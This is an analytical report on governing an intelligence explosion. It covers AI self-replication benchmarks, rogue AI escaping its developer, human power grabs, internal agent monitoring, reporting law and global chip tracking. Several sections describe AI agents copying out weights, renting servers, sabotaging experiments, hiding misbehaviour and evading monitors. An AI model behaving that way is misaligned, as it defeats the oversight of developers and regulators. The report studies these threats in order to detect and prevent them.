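An AI system self-replicates when it copies its weights to other machines and runs the copies there without human help. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tested the necessary skills separately: obtaining money and computing resources, copying out weights, installing them elsewhere and staying in operation. On 15 of 20 types of task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, this fell to 9 of 20. The models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

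These results probably understate what current systems can do, since the models date from early 2025 and the agents in the Hugging Face attack were plainly more capable. But completing the steps one at a time in controlled tests is much easier than completing all of them on the open internet while companies try to find and remove the intruder. The July attack showed that agents could enter other companies' servers, but not that they could run a frontier model there.

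Hardware seriously limits how far a rogue AI could spread. The largest models need servers with several specialised chips to run even one copy at a useful speed, so a rogue AI couldn't spread to millions of home computers as a virus can. Rented chips cost money, and the owner of stolen ones may notice that they are in use. But these limits are weakening, and if compute requirements keep falling at their recent rate, a model that needs a large server today may run on much cheaper equipment in a few years.

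A rogue AI that left its developer would also lose most of its ability to improve. A few copies on stolen servers would lack a huge research workforce and the chips to run experiments, and they might fall behind the systems that developers were still improving. The danger would be greater if the escaped copies could gather many chips, or if agents still working inside an AI company helped them.

### A small group escapes the checks on its power

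Humanity as a whole could lose control of AI even if the systems did exactly what their users wanted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this the risk of human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence. A group attempting a takeover would need privileged access to systems well ahead of everyone else's, and those systems would have to obey even illegal orders. The group would also have to act before outsiders found out or caught up.

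Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. Many of these checks depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs officials, soldiers and police officers to go along. If AI systems did those jobs, far fewer people could refuse. Company leaders could also use AI to persuade key decision-makers.

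A government could similarly exploit an intelligence explosion against other countries. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, particularly in cyberspace. Rivals who expected this might threaten or attack first, even if the leading state had no such plan.

Competition might keep such a lead small. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. But if the leading developer were progressing ten times as fast as today, a four-month gap would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. The gap would matter less if competitors accelerated too, or if the new capabilities helped defenders more than attackers.

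Turning superior intelligence into physical power would also take time, because laboratory experiments, factories and supplies of specialised materials would still be slow. Employees might also reveal the plan while it was under way. No one has yet seized power in this way, so the case for taking the risk seriously is based on reasoning about how institutions work.

### What a shutdown could reach

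Whether outsiders could end the process by shutting down the developer's machines depends on the route.

| Route | Where the systems run | Effect of shutting down the developer's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Progress outruns testing | Known data centres | Stops the process, if someone decides to act in time |
| A misaligned system shapes its successors | Known data centres | Stops the running systems, but stored models may have the same fault |
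| Systems leave their operator's machines | Machines with many owners, some of them unknown | Stops only the copies that are still with the developer |
| A small group escapes the checks on its power | Data centres that the group uses or controls | Stops the process, but the group may control the switch |

The "single site" is usually a few data centres, some of which may belong to other companies. This could help if a small group had taken over the developer, because an independent data centre operator could still cut off the developer's access to chips. If the government were part of the group, it could override the operator, and effective pressure would then have to come from other states or from people inside the country who still had some power.

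After a shutdown caused by a misaligned system, the developer would also have to decide which of its stored models it could trust. Restarting from the latest one might bring the problem back. The developer would need an earlier version that the system hadn't influenced, and records of the training data and code that the system couldn't have altered.

A shutdown works best before any weights have left the site where the model runs. After that, responders need ways to deal with an AI running in many places. A person could cause the same problem by stealing the weights, even if the model could not replicate itself. An open model has no single site to shut down from the day it is released. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face.

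## Warning signs and who can see them

Outsiders have the best chance of stopping runaway AI growth while the AI is still on its developer's machines, so they need to notice the growth early. Seven indicators could help them: the share of research that AI does, gains in algorithmic efficiency, the length of the tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up research, the size of the jumps between models, shifts of compute to internal research, and incidents inside companies. Independent researchers can measure some of these by testing released models, but for most of the others they depend on what companies choose to publish.

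### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic tracks this share with its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the task alone. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area had reached AL5.

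News reports and papers differ on the starting value. Raj reports less than 1% in February, and Ghaffary reports "effectively nothing at the start of the year" in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, while Chan, Winter and colleagues give 1% in March. The figures are compatible if the share was just under 1% in February and reached 1% a month later. Either way, almost all of the rise happened in about five months.

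IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company compiled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the automation level. Anthropic therefore relied on Claude to judge how much of the work Claude was doing. If Claude consistently overrates itself, the error distorts the 26% figure more than the trend, so the steep rise is more believable than the exact figure.

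Having AI do a large share of the work doesn't necessarily make research fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which implies that speeding up one part of a process makes the next slowest part the limit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by four Anthropic researchers (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), describes the same problem across the company. It found that by August AI agents were working six interactive hours for every hour an employee worked, and that even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

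OpenAI uses a different measure. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

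The two companies' claims are hard to compare because Anthropic estimates the share of its work that AI leads, while OpenAI describes the hardest kind of task its AI can do. OpenAI's claim could be true even if AI led very little of the company's research.

### How fast AI is improving

Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less compute to reach a fixed score on a test. Estimates of the current rate for training range from about threefold to about sixfold a year. For running a finished model, Chan, Winter and colleagues cite price falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year at a given level of performance, depending on the test and partly because of cheaper hardware. Because these estimates vary so much, nobody could reliably use them to detect a doubling of the pace.

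Efficiency can also appear to rise without any new ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. A company that only trained larger models could therefore seem to be making discoveries faster. The measure also leaves out the best achievable performance, which might stay the same even as matching old results took less compute.

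METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, comes closer to measuring useful work. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, it doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continued, by the middle of 2028 AI could complete tasks that take an expert several months.

The tests may not be able to show whether it does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. A model that could work for a month might get a similar result. The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. Chan, Padarath and colleagues noted in March that the most advanced model could complete tasks of only about 70 minutes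 if it had to succeed 80% of the time. That figure matters more to a company deciding whether to leave agents unsupervised.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic's safety policy contains the clearest numerical threshold for acceleration. Chan, Padarath and colleagues quote it as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which means sustaining double the pace for a year. Whether the company has reached this threshold depends partly on what the current pace is compared with.

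Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. In November, METR estimated that the pace had doubled from a year earlier. Both statements could be true because they use different baselines. More chips and staff could explain part of the doubling since the previous year. But AI was already helping then, so the pace might have more than doubled relative to research without AI. METR still found that the August report understated the acceleration.

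The policy's baseline of 2018 to 2024 creates another difficulty, because the pace of progress changed within that period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. This happened before AI systems did much research. Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning. An outsider looking only at the pace could easily mistake the change for the start of a feedback loop.

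Companies often try to isolate AI's contribution by asking staff how much more they get done with it. Such surveys are easy to run, but people may overrate a new tool or stop noticing one they use every day. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to these surveys. METR also criticised the report's argument for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all the research.

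Even an accurate productivity figure has to be converted into a pace of progress, and experts disagree widely about how. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed, or about 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, and puts the figure implied by a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project at around eight. A real fourfold gain would therefore be almost enough to double progress by Redwood's estimate, but far from enough by Anthropic's. Redwood doubts that the gain was really fourfold.

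*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, defines "self-sustaining acceleration" as the point at which AI systems can keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan, Winter and colleagues relied on this work when they judged the productivity gains too small for an explosion, though they add that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the necessary level. Their judgment is compatible with METR's estimate, because a company can double its pace with AI help, extra chips and new staff while its feedback loop is still too weak to sustain acceleration without the added chips and staff.

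To estimate the loop's strength better, outsiders would need to know how each developer divides its research spending among human staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Companies rarely publish these figures.

### Compute and incidents inside companies

If AI takes over research, a developer will probably use more of its chips to run research agents and fewer to serve customers. Field and colleagues heard about this trade-off in 10 of their 25 interviews, and one researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in salaries. The developer already knows how it divides its chips because it has to budget for them. Competitors could learn a great deal from those figures, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that many frontier companies stopped disclosing even their main training compute in 2024.

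Anthropic has published figures for one week in July. According to Raj, safety work received about 6% of the compute for AI research, and about 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. These figures help people judge the company's priorities, but a regulator watching for runaway capability growth would want regular reports of how compute is split between research and customers. That split can also mislead, because weak sales would raise research's share by freeing chips, while more efficient agents could do much more research without any increase in its share.

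The price of compute gives outsiders an indirect clue. In spring 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that prices might be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. This is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary customer demand would also push up prices.

Incidents are more useful for judging whether people still have control than for measuring how fast AI is advancing. Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to record each case in which an AI system tries to sabotage an experiment, hide misbehaviour or manipulate a test, along with how staff found out and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal. Anthropic hasn't done all of this, but it has released monitoring figures. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any time in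 August. A monitor checked each action before it was carried out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person.

A blocked action may be a harmless mistake, and a rising count of blocked actions could mean worse behaviour, more agents or better monitoring. Companies could partly resolve this ambiguity by telling a test agent to sabotage a project and checking whether their monitors notice. If they catch 40% of these planted attempts and find 20 real ones, the true number might be about 50. That estimate assumes real sabotage is as easy to spot as the planted kind, but an agent trying to hide would probably be harder to catch.

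### A false alarm and a missed one

There is no agreed threshold for the start of an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues leave a precise test for future work, and company policies don't settle the matter either. Anthropic's threshold is based on the pace of progress, while OpenAI's is based on whether its models help researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. Both companies now publish figures on automation and oversight, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.

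The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how a regulator could raise a false alarm. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post on the release, estimates from Anthropic's graph that the company's best model went from about 153 to 161 points on a capabilities index in two months, a gain that had previously taken about six. Anthropic calculated the new growth rate in two ways. If the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth had risen 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it began with the next model, Opus 4.6, growth had risen 4.3-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. A regulator that ordered an emergency response whenever the growth rate doubled would have acted on the second calculation but not the first.

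There were good reasons to wait. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Mythos Preview seemed to belong to a new, larger class of models, so extra compute might explain a one-off jump, and that Anthropic might have tuned its models to its own tests. Later results support this caution. At 67.4 points a year, the best score would have reached about 189 by early September. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, the leading model at the time, 167, almost exactly what the old trend predicts from 161. Anthropic and Epoch AI may not score models identically, but that is unlikely to explain a 22-point gap. A regulator that had halted research in April to stop a fourfold acceleration would have been wrong, and would have given companies an excuse to ignore the next warning. However, METR's November estimate suggests there was a smaller acceleration, at least at Anthropic.

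Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that at a company where AI does nearly everything, one remaining human task can hold back progress. They add that automating this task might speed up research dramatically while barely changing the indicators, so the acceleration could go unnoticed.

Suppose a company divides its research into 50 kinds of task, and each round of research takes 20 weeks. Two of the tasks, choosing what to try and deciding whether to trust the results, take ten of those weeks. AI then takes over the other 48 and finishes them in one week instead of ten. The company's automation index is now 96%, but a round still takes 11 weeks, so research is only 1.8 times as fast as before. A new model then takes over the last two tasks and finishes them in one week. The index rises four points to 100%, but a round now takes two weeks, so research is ten times as fast as it was at the start.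 In the next three months the company could complete six rounds, which used to take more than two years.

Anyone watching the index would see a small final step after a much larger rise that had caused no trouble. The change would be much clearer in the generation time, which falls from 11 weeks to two, but only after the acceleration had begun. Someone inside the company might notice the danger earlier, when managers first considered letting AI choose the experiments.

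### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all at least partly cover AI systems that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper analysed these laws as they stood in January 2026, along with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to specific ways of complying with the AI Act. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

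| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal use | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Confidential risk summary every quarter | High-level safety framework; detailed model report only when the model goes on the market |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Duty to report covers unreleased models |
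| Other help for regulators | Protection for employees who raise concerns | Developers must register every two years | Developers must assess risks throughout a model's life |

The two state laws also require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must review their assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could argue that a model helping hundreds of researchers is still in development.

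The EU rules depend on whether a company has put a system "into service", which can include its own use. Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt, but Kwon and Casper think that using AI to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify for the exemption. If they are right, the law covers automated AI research, but regulators would still receive much less detail about an internal model than about one on sale.

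All three sets of rules let the developer decide whether a change to its model is important enough to report. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change seemed important. The quarterly summary might mention this, but regulators in California and New York don't receive the underlying test results and have no independent way to check the summary.

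The summaries also concern catastrophic risk rather than the speed of research. A developer could double its pace of research, sincerely judge the risk to be low, and have no obligation to report the doubling. The missed alarm in the 50-task example could therefore happen at a company that obeyed all of these laws.

The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the US Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would need to know which company to ask. The bill's ban on deploying unapproved systems applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, so a company could avoid it indefinitely by keeping its best model to itself. This is a realistic possibility, since 17 of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for internal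 use.

### How outsiders could see more

The simplest improvement is to require every frontier developer to report the same figures, calculated in the same way. Chan, Padarath and colleagues set out 14 metrics and consider four especially suitable for confidential reports to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, incidents of subversion, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to compute. Independent groups could estimate some other figures from public information, for example by counting researchers through their LinkedIn profiles.

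To protect trade secrets, governments might publish or even collect only industry-wide totals. These totals could make it hard to detect an explosion that begins at one company. If one of five developers tripled its pace and the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 40%. Regulators need company-level figures even if the public sees only the total.

Even on a standard form, a developer might understate automation because it fears intervention, or overstate it to impress investors. Outside organisations could run the staff surveys and check samples of the records, much as they already test models. Chan, Winter and colleagues go further, suggesting that auditors or government bodies evaluate research systems before a company uses them internally. They would reserve the strictest rules for companies whose AI is at the frontier of research ability or above some meaningful level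 of it.

Embedded evaluators would work inside the company and see changes as they happened. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees' to systems, processes and data. In the 50-task example, they could learn that managers were about to hand the last two tasks to AI, which no quarterly figure would show. But the company chooses whom to invite and can end the arrangement. It may also remove the most informative evidence before publication, as METR found during its review of Anthropic.

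Government supervisors would have a legal right to stay. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and Kwon and Casper describe their real-time access to monitoring data. Chan, Winter and colleagues also cite the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks. A similar supervisor for AI companies could sit in on decisions about new training runs, question staff and inspect the agents' logs without waiting for an incident report.

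Supervising AI development would be harder in some ways than inspecting a nuclear reactor, because automated research has no agreed limit like the one for a reactor's temperature. With tens of thousands of agents at work, the supervisor would also need AI to read the logs, preferably a model from a different developer. Each additional person with access could leak valuable research or help someone steal the weights. The government would also learn which company was ahead and how, and could misuse that knowledge to favour one developer or seize the technology. Dividing access between a regulator and independent auditors would reduce the danger of such misuse, but more people would then know the secrets.

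Field and colleagues found that the researchers they interviewed were split on whether governments should set "red lines", meaning limits that would trigger a major response, but almost all favoured measures to make AI research more visible. Reporting rules may therefore be easier to agree on than limits. Regulators would still have to decide in advance which readings justify a closer inspection and which justify a halt, because a developer racing its competitors will have strong reason to dispute the readings once they start to rise.

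## Finding the world's AI chips

Reporting rules and resident inspectors work only at developers that a government already knows about. Ruling out a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the parties that monitor an agreement, would require searching the whole world. Most proposed searches would look for chips.

### Why the search is for chips

A frontier training run needs many thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to make and hard to power in secret. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that few companies design such chips (Nvidia in the US and Huawei in China, for example) and few factories can produce them. The main manufacturers include TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the US and SMIC in China. The most advanced factories depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

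Most of the chips are in a few places too. Daniel Kokotajlo heads the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies. If so, inspectors could ignore laptops and small firms' servers, at least at first.

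The number of factories may not stay small. OODA Loop's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* relays a Reuters report that former ASML engineers finished building a prototype lithography machine in early 2025, in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. A prototype is far from a working factory, but a state that made its own machines could eventually produce chips that appear in no foreign company's records.

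Inspectors would also have to establish that a country has no chips beyond those it shows them, which the country can't easily prove. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists proving a negative among the main challenges of checking AI agreements.

### Tracing chips from factory to owner

To trace chips, auditors start with the number each factory has made. They follow the sales records to the buyers, count the chips they find, and subtract that count from the total. If factories had made 10 million chips and auditors had found 9.9 million, the auditors would still have to explain the other 100,000, some of which might be broken and some hidden.

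The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario in which the US and China track down the world's AI chips in 2029 under an agreement called Plan A. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) declare them first. Within a year, inspectors account for every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. About 1% of the compute sold can't be traced to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or owners retired old chips. Satellite images then reveal half of the missing compute, and both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who hands over the rest.

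Those percentages come from a scenario, and the real record is less encouraging. Epoch AI, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), estimated with 90% confidence that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, they miss more than half of the smuggled compute.

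Analysts can sometimes find chip purchases in records that the buyers publish. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related purchasing documents that the Chinese military published, which show it acquiring advanced US chips. This method works now, but a government that wanted to hide a project would presumably stop publishing its purchases.

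Tracing is the easiest way to find new chips, because manufacturers already know their direct customers. It works much less well for older chips that have passed through several resellers.

### Registering owners

A sales record shows where a chip went when it was sold, while a register would also require owners to report when they moved, resold or scrapped it. Most current checks take place before export. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes how exporters can search corporate filings for a buyer's links to restricted organisations and compare the buyer's stated use of the chips with its line of business. IAPS considers the filings search a good preventive screen but says it can't provide continuing monitoring.

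A register would miss owners who lie, and might miss those who split their chips among shell companies. If the threshold were 2,800 H100-equivalents, an owner would need more than 500 companies to hide 1.5 million. Those companies would require a lot of fake paperwork, which a state could produce more easily than a smuggler.

Governments could set up a register without new technology, but they would have to agree on who runs it and who can read it. An enemy could use a full list of data centres to choose what to bomb. The power to license buyers would also let a few governments decide who can build advanced AI. In Alexander's account of Plan A, the US and China control the supply, while other countries join as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. Those countries might reasonably object to this arrangement even if it worked.

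### Location attestation

On-chip location attestation verifies roughly where a chip is. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A server in Singapore could use this to confirm that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia had not gone to Beijing. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem closer.

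This method could track a chip after its sale without an inspector's visit, and it need only reveal a general location. Its main weakness is that someone who extracted the secret key could put it in another device near the server and take the chip anywhere. The system also couldn't locate chips that lack the feature. Nor could it locate a chip that was switched off or disconnected, although the missing response could prompt an inspection.

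The technology isn't ready to support a treaty between rivals. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that government and industry develop prototypes of AI verification technology, create hardware testbeds, hold prize competitions and build a fully verifiable data centre. Those are early steps, and attackers would then need time to try to break the resulting systems. Even a secure system would show only where a chip was, so inspectors would need other methods to check what it was computing.

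### Detecting data centres

Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines of large data centres, and grid operators can see how much electricity these sites use. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a million of them would need up to 700 megawatts before cooling, roughly the output of a large power station. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same amount of compute is easier to hide.

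A state could also choose a site that hides a data centre's electricity demand. The AI Futures Project worked through a scenario in which China builds a covert data centre under a hydroelectric station, where the electricity would not have to pass through the public grid. A steelworks could hide the demand too, because it already uses a lot of power.

The Washington Times (2025) described an underwater data centre off the Chinese island of Hainan. It sits about 27 metres down and supports AI assistants handling some 7,000 conversations a second. The project was not covert, but an overhead photograph of such a site might show little besides the sea. Business records can help in these cases. *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the intelligence company Strider and the US think tank SCSP, identified 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres. It also found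 plans for far more computing capacity than the official targets.

Governments and companies already have satellite images good enough to find large conventional data centers. The images are more useful for checking a country's declarations than for proving that it has no hidden sites. This is one reason to start the search with the chips' supply chain.

### Informants and intelligence

People who buy, install or use hidden chips can reveal things that cameras can't see, including a project's purpose. The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives two reasons secrecy might fail. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and the risk of a leak rises with the project's importance and the number of people who know about it.

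A project is also more likely to be exposed the longer it runs. Suppose 500 people know about it, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in any year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 39% in the first year and more than 99% over ten years. A state that isolates its staff and threatens their families could reduce the risk considerably, and a foreign agency might not believe an informant.

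*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will flood the world with disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where officers will meet their sources. Intelligence agencies are ready to look for covert projects now, but no treaty can guarantee that they will have a source with access to one.

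### How much compute a state could hide

Summaries of Plan A often say that the US and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. That figure comes from Alexander, who attributes it to the AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects. Hamamoto notes that in the scenario's main text, each side is instead confident, after a year of declarations and inspections, that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute.

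The supplement, as quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". This assumes that the US carries out the plan competently and that China begins a competent effort to divert chips one year before the deal. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly 0.5% of the world total of about 280 million implied by the registration threshold.

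The reasoning behind these numbers is that new chips come from a few factories, most existing chips are in enormous buildings, and most of the rest can be found through customer records. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents need not contradict this, because that would be only about 0.2% of the scenario's world total. But the estimate covers only chips smuggled by the end of 2025, and the hidden share could be much larger by 2029 if smuggling grew as fast as legal sales.

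Alexander's summary can also mislead readers about how much one country could hide. He says that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be in inspected data centres, but the supplement's range is a share of the world's compute. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, hiding 1.4% of the world total would mean hiding 14% of its own.

The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still quite uncertain. Finding 98.5% or 99% of the world's compute is therefore a plausible goal for a well-run agreement, but nobody has shown that inspectors can do it.

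### What a project with the hidden 1.5% could do

Suppose a government hides 1.5% of the world's AI compute. The world's total is 67 times as large, or about six doublings. If the covert project's software doubled in efficiency every 4.5 months, the starting pace in the earlier worked example, then after about 27 months the hidden chips could do as much as all the world's AI chips could with the original software.

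Yet Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project calculated such a project would need "north of a decade" to produce an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. The crucial assumption is that the project must make most of its own software improvements with very little compute. The 4.5-month pace comes from an industry with vast numbers of chips for experiments. In the scenario's covert-project branch, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. The project therefore has about 1/200 as much research compute as everyone else combined.

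The time needed for the six doublings depends on how much this shortage slows the work.

| Pace of the covert project's software progress | Time to close a 67-fold gap |
|---|---|
| One doubling every 4.5 months | 27 months |
| Half that pace | 4.5 years |
| A quarter | 9 years |
| A tenth | 23 years |

With 67 times less compute, the project would be short of both experiments and automated staff. If this made its research about four and a half times slower, the delay would be more than a decade. That is much more plausible than research becoming 67 times slower, in which case closing the gap would take about 150 years. The larger slowdown seems too pessimistic about what good researchers can learn from small experiments.

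The estimate looks weaker if the covert project can get its software from elsewhere. In an exchange in *Additional research for Plan A*, one participant notes that algorithms spread to covert projects while compute does not. Plan A would make companies publish their research, which a covert team could also read. The plan therefore aims for declared projects to advance mainly by adding chips, with regulators holding back better algorithms. If the regulators failed and efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months in public, the covert project could keep pace without making the discoveries itself. The 27-month figure would then be more realistic than a decade.

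The covert project may also not need to close the whole 67-fold gap, since no single developer has all the world's compute. If the leading developer had a tenth of it, that developer would have 6.7 times as much compute as the covert project. Closing that gap would take about a year at the full pace and four years at a quarter of it. The project would also start with whatever models and methods existed when the deal took effect. One participant in the same discussion considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins deep into an intelligence explosion than if it begins a year before AI can automate coding.

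Chip failures and espionage also favour the inspectors. A critic of Plan A, commenting on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, believes that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a covert project lasting more than a decade would have to replace its chips at least twice while inspectors were watching the factories. The critic also guesses that espionage would have an over 70% chance of uncovering a covert project in a world that had already destroyed its chip factories.

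Kokotajlo argues more broadly that if a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny amount of compute, the largest open projects could probably do it in a few months. Anyone who thinks covert projects are that dangerous should therefore be even more worried about having no agreement. This is a good reply to people who would rather keep racing, but it doesn't show that chip tracking would contain the covert project. If AI needs so little compute, tracking might only delay the danger by a couple of years.

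### Cheaper training on scattered hardware

AI chips become harder to track as distributed training improves. It lets several data centres work as one, so a covert project could avoid building a conspicuous site. The chips would still have to exchange large amounts of data, and every extra site would need staff and equipment that might attract attention. Tracing chips from the factory would still work because it doesn't depend on the chips being together, which makes it a better foundation for tracking than satellite detection.

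More efficient algorithms are a bigger problem because they reduce the number of chips an evader needs. If the compute required for a given result keeps falling threefold a year, a cluster just below the threshold of 2,800 H100-equivalents could, in five years, match what 680,000 can do today. Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would have to monitor more owners each time.

Monitoring might eventually have to extend to universities, small businesses and people with powerful gaming computers. Alexander thinks that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, rivals can no longer make an agreement that doesn't depend on trust, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He adds that fully stopping this trend might require measures that seem authoritarian. Chip tracking is therefore best seen as a temporary measure, and how long it works depends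 on how quickly algorithms improve.

Some critics think that date could arrive suddenly. One commenter on *AI 2040* expects researchers to discover a learning algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Another replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which would make such a discovery less likely. The past record can't rule it out, though, and one such discovery would be enough to defeat the system.

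### Law and practice at the end of 2026

US rules track chip sales more than chip locations. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to trace their chips through the supply chain to the end users. Recent guidance also lists warning signs for resellers and distributors. C4ADS still found gaps in enforcement and called for stronger checks on intermediaries.

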